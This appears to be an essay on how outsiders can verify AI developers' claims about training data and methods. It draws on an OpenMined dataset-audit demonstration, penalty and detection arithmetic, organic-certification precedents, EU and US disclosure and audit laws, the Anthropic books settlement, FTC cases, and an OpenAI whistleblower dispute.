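Sometimes an outsider needs the answer to only one question. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with the AI research group EleutherAI, which hosted a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most of the dataset was ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied some documents about biological agents.

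The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and RSV, a common respiratory virus. All three were fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous agents. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure as the real data, then wrote a keyword search and tested it on the mock data. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results. The evaluator received only a summary.

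The search flagged roughly 60 documents and confirmed that the dataset contained such material. It worked best for "subtilis", where 79 percent of the flagged documents were relevant and the search found 79 percent of the relevant ones. For "RSV", only 11 percent of the flagged documents were relevant, and the search missed 40 percent of the relevant ones. OpenMined could calculate these rates because it already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator who did not know that could easily take a search that found nothing as proof that the dataset contained nothing relevant.

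The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved code on the promised data. OpenMined lists proving this as future work. A company that wanted to hide something could run the search on a cleaned copy of the data. A company could rule this out by committing to the dataset before training and running the search on a protected chip, which would sign the hashes of the code and the data along with the answer. The auditor would still need evidence, perhaps from replay, that the company had trained its model on that dataset.

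### A perfect proof of the wrong statement

Critics could object that all these methods check only the statement someone wrote down, so even a perfect proof is worthless if it proves the wrong statement. This objection is strongest for claims about principles.

Suppose a company's principles require its model to be honest without being needlessly harsh. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café. One answer praises the idea and mentions in its last line that the rent looks high. Another begins by explaining that the café would lose money at that rent. The grader gives the first answer 8 points and the second 6, so training makes answers like the first more likely.

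A proof could show that the company used the declared data and code, that the declared grader gave those scores, and that the weights changed accordingly. Even then, somebody has to read the two answers and decide whether the first was honest enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives a simpler example of the same problem. A trusted computer can show that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was accurate.

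The objection is weaker for claims that are already precise. "We used fewer than 10²⁶ operations" leaves little to interpret once everyone agrees on what to count. Claims about data fall in between. Balan, Learney and Wood found in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) that existing methods could not fully verify how a company turns raw data into a training set. A company could therefore prove that it trained on a file called "filtered web text" without proving that the filter had worked.

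A proof can have some worth even for principles, because it can include human judgements. For example, it could be used in the comparison suggested earlier, between a grader's scores and independent readers' choices on, say, 1,000 pairs of answers. The company would commit to its grader before seeing the pairs, then prove how often the grader agreed with the readers, without revealing the grader.

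Proving the grader's scores may already be practical. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model on 2,048 tokens. If the grader were that size and scored each answer in a single run, proving all 2,000 scores would take about 450 chip-hours, or four and a half hours on 100 chips. The company would still need replay or a protected chip to show that it had used this grader in training.

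## What happens when a false claim is found

The checks described so far affect the chance that somebody discovers a false training claim. A company deciding whether to lie will also consider what discovery would cost it. Suppose a false claim brings a gain G, somebody discovers it with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty S. On average, cheating pays unless

p × S > G.

A company might advertise "only licensed data" but save $10 million by copying some of the data without permission. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, any penalty above $20 million makes the lie unprofitable on average. If the chance is 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.

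The sampling formula shows how penalties can make up for weak inspection. Suppose 0.1 percent of the company's training files are unlicensed, and an auditor checks files at random.

| Random checks | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to outweigh a $10 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 100 | 9.5% | $105 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | $16 million |
| 3,000 | 95% | $10.5 million |

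An auditor who can make only 100 checks instead of 1,000 needs the legal penalty to be between six and seven times as large.

A large penalty doesn't deter a false claim if the chance of discovery is zero, for example because the company left the unlicensed files out of the record that the auditor samples. Raising the penalty also has no effect once it exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up worth $50 million has no more to lose from a $1 billion penalty than from a $105 million one. The law may also cap the penalty. California, New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation of their main AI safety laws, so a company that gains $10 million from a lie still profits even if discovery is certain.

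Very large penalties can hurt honest companies and may stop companies from reporting their mistakes. If an audit wrongly fails an honest company 1 percent of the time, a $1 billion penalty costs that company an average of $10 million per audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported a mistake of their own, disclosing that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought. If hiding such an error carried a 10 percent chance of a $100 million penalty, a company that cared only about money would disclose it only if disclosure cost less than $10 million. Regulators can encourage disclosure by setting much lower penalties for self-reported errors.

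### Losing the label, or the right to grant it

A seller who passes off ordinary food as organic can lose certification, pay a civil penalty or, like Randy Constant, receive a prison sentence. But according to USDA's *Settlement Agreements*, the department often settles instead of trying to suspend or revoke a certificate. The business must agree to follow the rules, and sometimes pays a reduced penalty. A business that contests the loss of its certificate at a hearing stays certified until its appeal ends. When the department found antibiotics in "antibiotic-free" beef, it only sent letters.

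The department, as accreditor, can also act against a lax certifier. In the 2000s, American Food Safety Institute International in Wisconsin, which had about 30 clients, became the first organic certifier to lose its accreditation. New Hope Network's *Organic certifier's accreditation revoked* (2008) quotes the department as citing "seven serious violations". According to Restaurant Business, the grounds included failing to disclose conflicts of interest, certifying a business that used seeds treated with prohibited substances, and failing to act against a company that had broken the rules. The certifier's president said it had been "fully compliant".

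On 19 December 2008 the US Department of Agriculture announced it had revoked the accreditation of the California Crop Improvement Association. Auditors had found ten deficiencies, and the association had corrected only four of them in a year, according to The Cornucopia Institute's *USDA Pulls Plug on Organic Certification Agent* (2008). The department spent three years trying to get the California Organic Farmers Association to correct violations before revoking its accreditation, as The Produce News' *USDA revokes accreditation for California Organic Farmers Association* reports.

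An accreditor can also remove only part of a certifier's authority. In 2010 the Organic Crop Improvement Association agreed to stop certifying in China. It could reapply after a year, but only with inspectors who had no connection to any Chinese government body (Greenhouse Management's *OCIA banned from operating in China*). The association said nobody had ever identified a Chinese product it had wrongly certified.

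A certifier that loses its accreditation must stop certifying and hand over its records, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2005). USDA's *Oversight Update* explains that the certifier's clients then have 60 days to apply to another certifier and keep their certificates in the meantime. If the certifier requests a hearing, it can go on certifying until the hearing is over.

An accreditor's threat to exclude a certifier is probably most credible when the certifier is small. If a certifier with thirty farms is excluded, those farms can find a new one fairly easily, but thousands of farms might not, and the accreditor knows this. AI would have a similar problem because so few organisations can assess how a leading model was trained. An accreditor might be reluctant to exclude one of them altogether, so milder sanctions would help, such as barring an assessor from one kind of work.

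### What the law requires companies to disclose

Only the first two laws in this table deal directly with training data. The others concern safety procedures and the people who audit them.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who may check | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of training content, on an official template | The EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
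| California AB 2013 | A summary of training datasets, covering twelve topics | The law names nobody | None in the law itself | In force since January 2026; appeal pending when last reported, in July |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, transparency reports and serious incidents | The state attorney general enforces it; no required audit | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
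| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor that the developer hires | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Starts in January 2027; audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | SB 813 requires nothing from developers | Auditors that the state has approved or registered | SB 813 sets none for developers | Signed in September 2026; approval criteria due by January 2028 |
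| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None | A state commission is studying how to license auditors |

### The EU's training summaries

Developers use the EU's template to report the size of the training data, the public and private datasets used, and the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of data, according to PYMNTS. Developers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary for it.

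The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine a company, and order it to correct a problem (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. If the chance of discovery were only 2 percent, the expected loss from that fine would be €12 million, still more than a €10 million gain.

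The office, however, checks whether a company has filled in the template properly, not whether each copyrighted work was in the data. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) says the summaries offer transparency in aggregate rather than precise detail. A company could therefore omit a small pirated dataset from an otherwise good summary, and this review would be unlikely to reveal it.

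In March 2026, AI developers were required to publish summaries of their training data but could not yet be fined for failing to do so. At that point OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries that followed the template, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. All three have since published some. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought 20 were missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). By early December it had found 80 and listed 46 models without one. Part of the increase comes from new models and more searching, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines also contributed.

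The summaries are often vague. In August the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so outsiders could not look up which pages it contained. In December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Two models from the small French company Pleias got an A+ for both, so a very good summary is possible, at least for a developer with simpler data and fewer secrets.

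Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to the Dublin lab's page, the office is still investigating whether the summaries comply.

### California's disclosure laws

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish the sources of their training data, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law has no penalty clause, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a $10 million penalty would require at least 4,000 violations.

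xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it violates the company's free speech and property rights. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling later in the year.

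SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it, and OpenAI (2026) published one in May partly to meet this requirement. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It might therefore apply to a training claim that a company uses to argue its model is safe, such as "training did not incentivize subversion", but it would not cover a false claim about book licences.

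### Three states' plans for audits

According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor will therefore examine a training claim only if it matters to the developer's safety framework.

The developer must give the auditor access to all necessary materials, but the developer decides what to redact before sending the report to the state. It must describe and justify the redactions, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. No state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer also chooses its auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old rules.

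California's SB 813 creates something closer to an accreditor. A state agency must write criteria for approving auditors and procedures for removing them. It must consider removal for false statements in an audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An approved auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an approved auditor. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider an audit as evidence but does not have to accept its conclusion. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from doing audits.

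Virginia's HB 797 calls for a state commission to recommend a licensing system. Legislators are likely to consider it in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. No audits have yet been completed under the three states' laws, so nobody knows how strict the auditors will be.

### What a lawsuit revealed about Anthropic's books

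A lawsuit can reveal records that a company has never shown an auditor. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic. Their complaint centred on Books3, the pirated collection in The Pile, but discovery revealed many more pirated books. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) summarises the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in early 2021 and at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis that June. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate library. It trained various models on different subsets of these collections. Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on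 pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files.

Discovery did not produce a complete training record. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data behind various models, then took it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing about it when Judge William Alsup ruled in June. He criticised Anthropic for resisting questions about which copies it had used, and treated the gaps in the evidence as counting against the company.

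Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The two sides agreed to settle that August, before a trial. In July 2026 another judge approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals since then, mostly over lawyers' fees, could delay payments to authors.

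The same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that the law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work. The maximum total would have been $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle. If licences would have cost, say, $500 per work, Anthropic saved $241 million by not buying them. The expected loss from a $1.5 billion payment exceeds that saving if the chance of discovery is above 16 percent.

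But Anthropic paid for copying books, and the ruling did not depend on what it had told users about its data. A company that bought every book it trained on and then denied training on any of them would have owed nothing on these grounds.

Legal discovery is also slow and partial. More than four years passed between the first download and the ruling, and some filings stayed sealed until January 2026. The authors could demand documents because they owned copyrights and had lawyers willing to take the case. A user who suspects that a grader rewarded longer conversations would find it much harder to obtain documents.

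### False advertising about training

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against a false training claim even if the training was legal. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming to have trained its facial recognition software on millions of faces, when the company had allegedly used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising that it had developed its detector of AI-written text using a wide range of material, when the underlying model had allegedly been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing.

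Both companies settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Neither settlement included a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the settlement.

In a 2021 settlement, the FTC also required the photo app Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC alleged that the app had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. Losing a model can be a much larger penalty than a fine, and the penalty grows with the model's value. This remedy would suit a broken promise such as "not trained on your chats", although a court might hesitate to order the deletion of a model that millions of people use.

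All three cases involved fairly specific claims. A claim to have trained a model on "millions of faces" is false if there were 100,000. The FTC, like an auditor, would have more trouble with "trained according to our principles" because it is less specific.

### Employees who know the claim is false

Engineers who prepared the data or wrote the graders may know that a training claim is false before any inspector arrives. Suppose 50 employees know, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

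1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent.

If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance of reporting a false claim to half a percent, the chance that at least one person reports it falls to 22 percent. The penalty needed to outweigh a $10 million gain then rises from about $16 million to $45 million.

SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Illinois adopted similar protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators removed such protections from the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, before passing it. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI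 developers.

A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later they denied wrongdoing in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed it to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

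Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

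The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he wasn't allowed to share. But OpenAI has not said what information it means or which rule the researchers broke, so its other employees cannot easily tell what would get them fired. If they tell assessors less as a result, the company's training claims become harder to check, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

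SB 53 protects disclosures to certain recipients, but it does not list private evaluators among them. An employee who told METR about a faulty grader might therefore have less legal protection than one who told the attorney general, even though METR would be more likely to understand the problem. OpenAI and its embedded assessors could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing on which subjects any employee may discuss with an assessor without prior approval.
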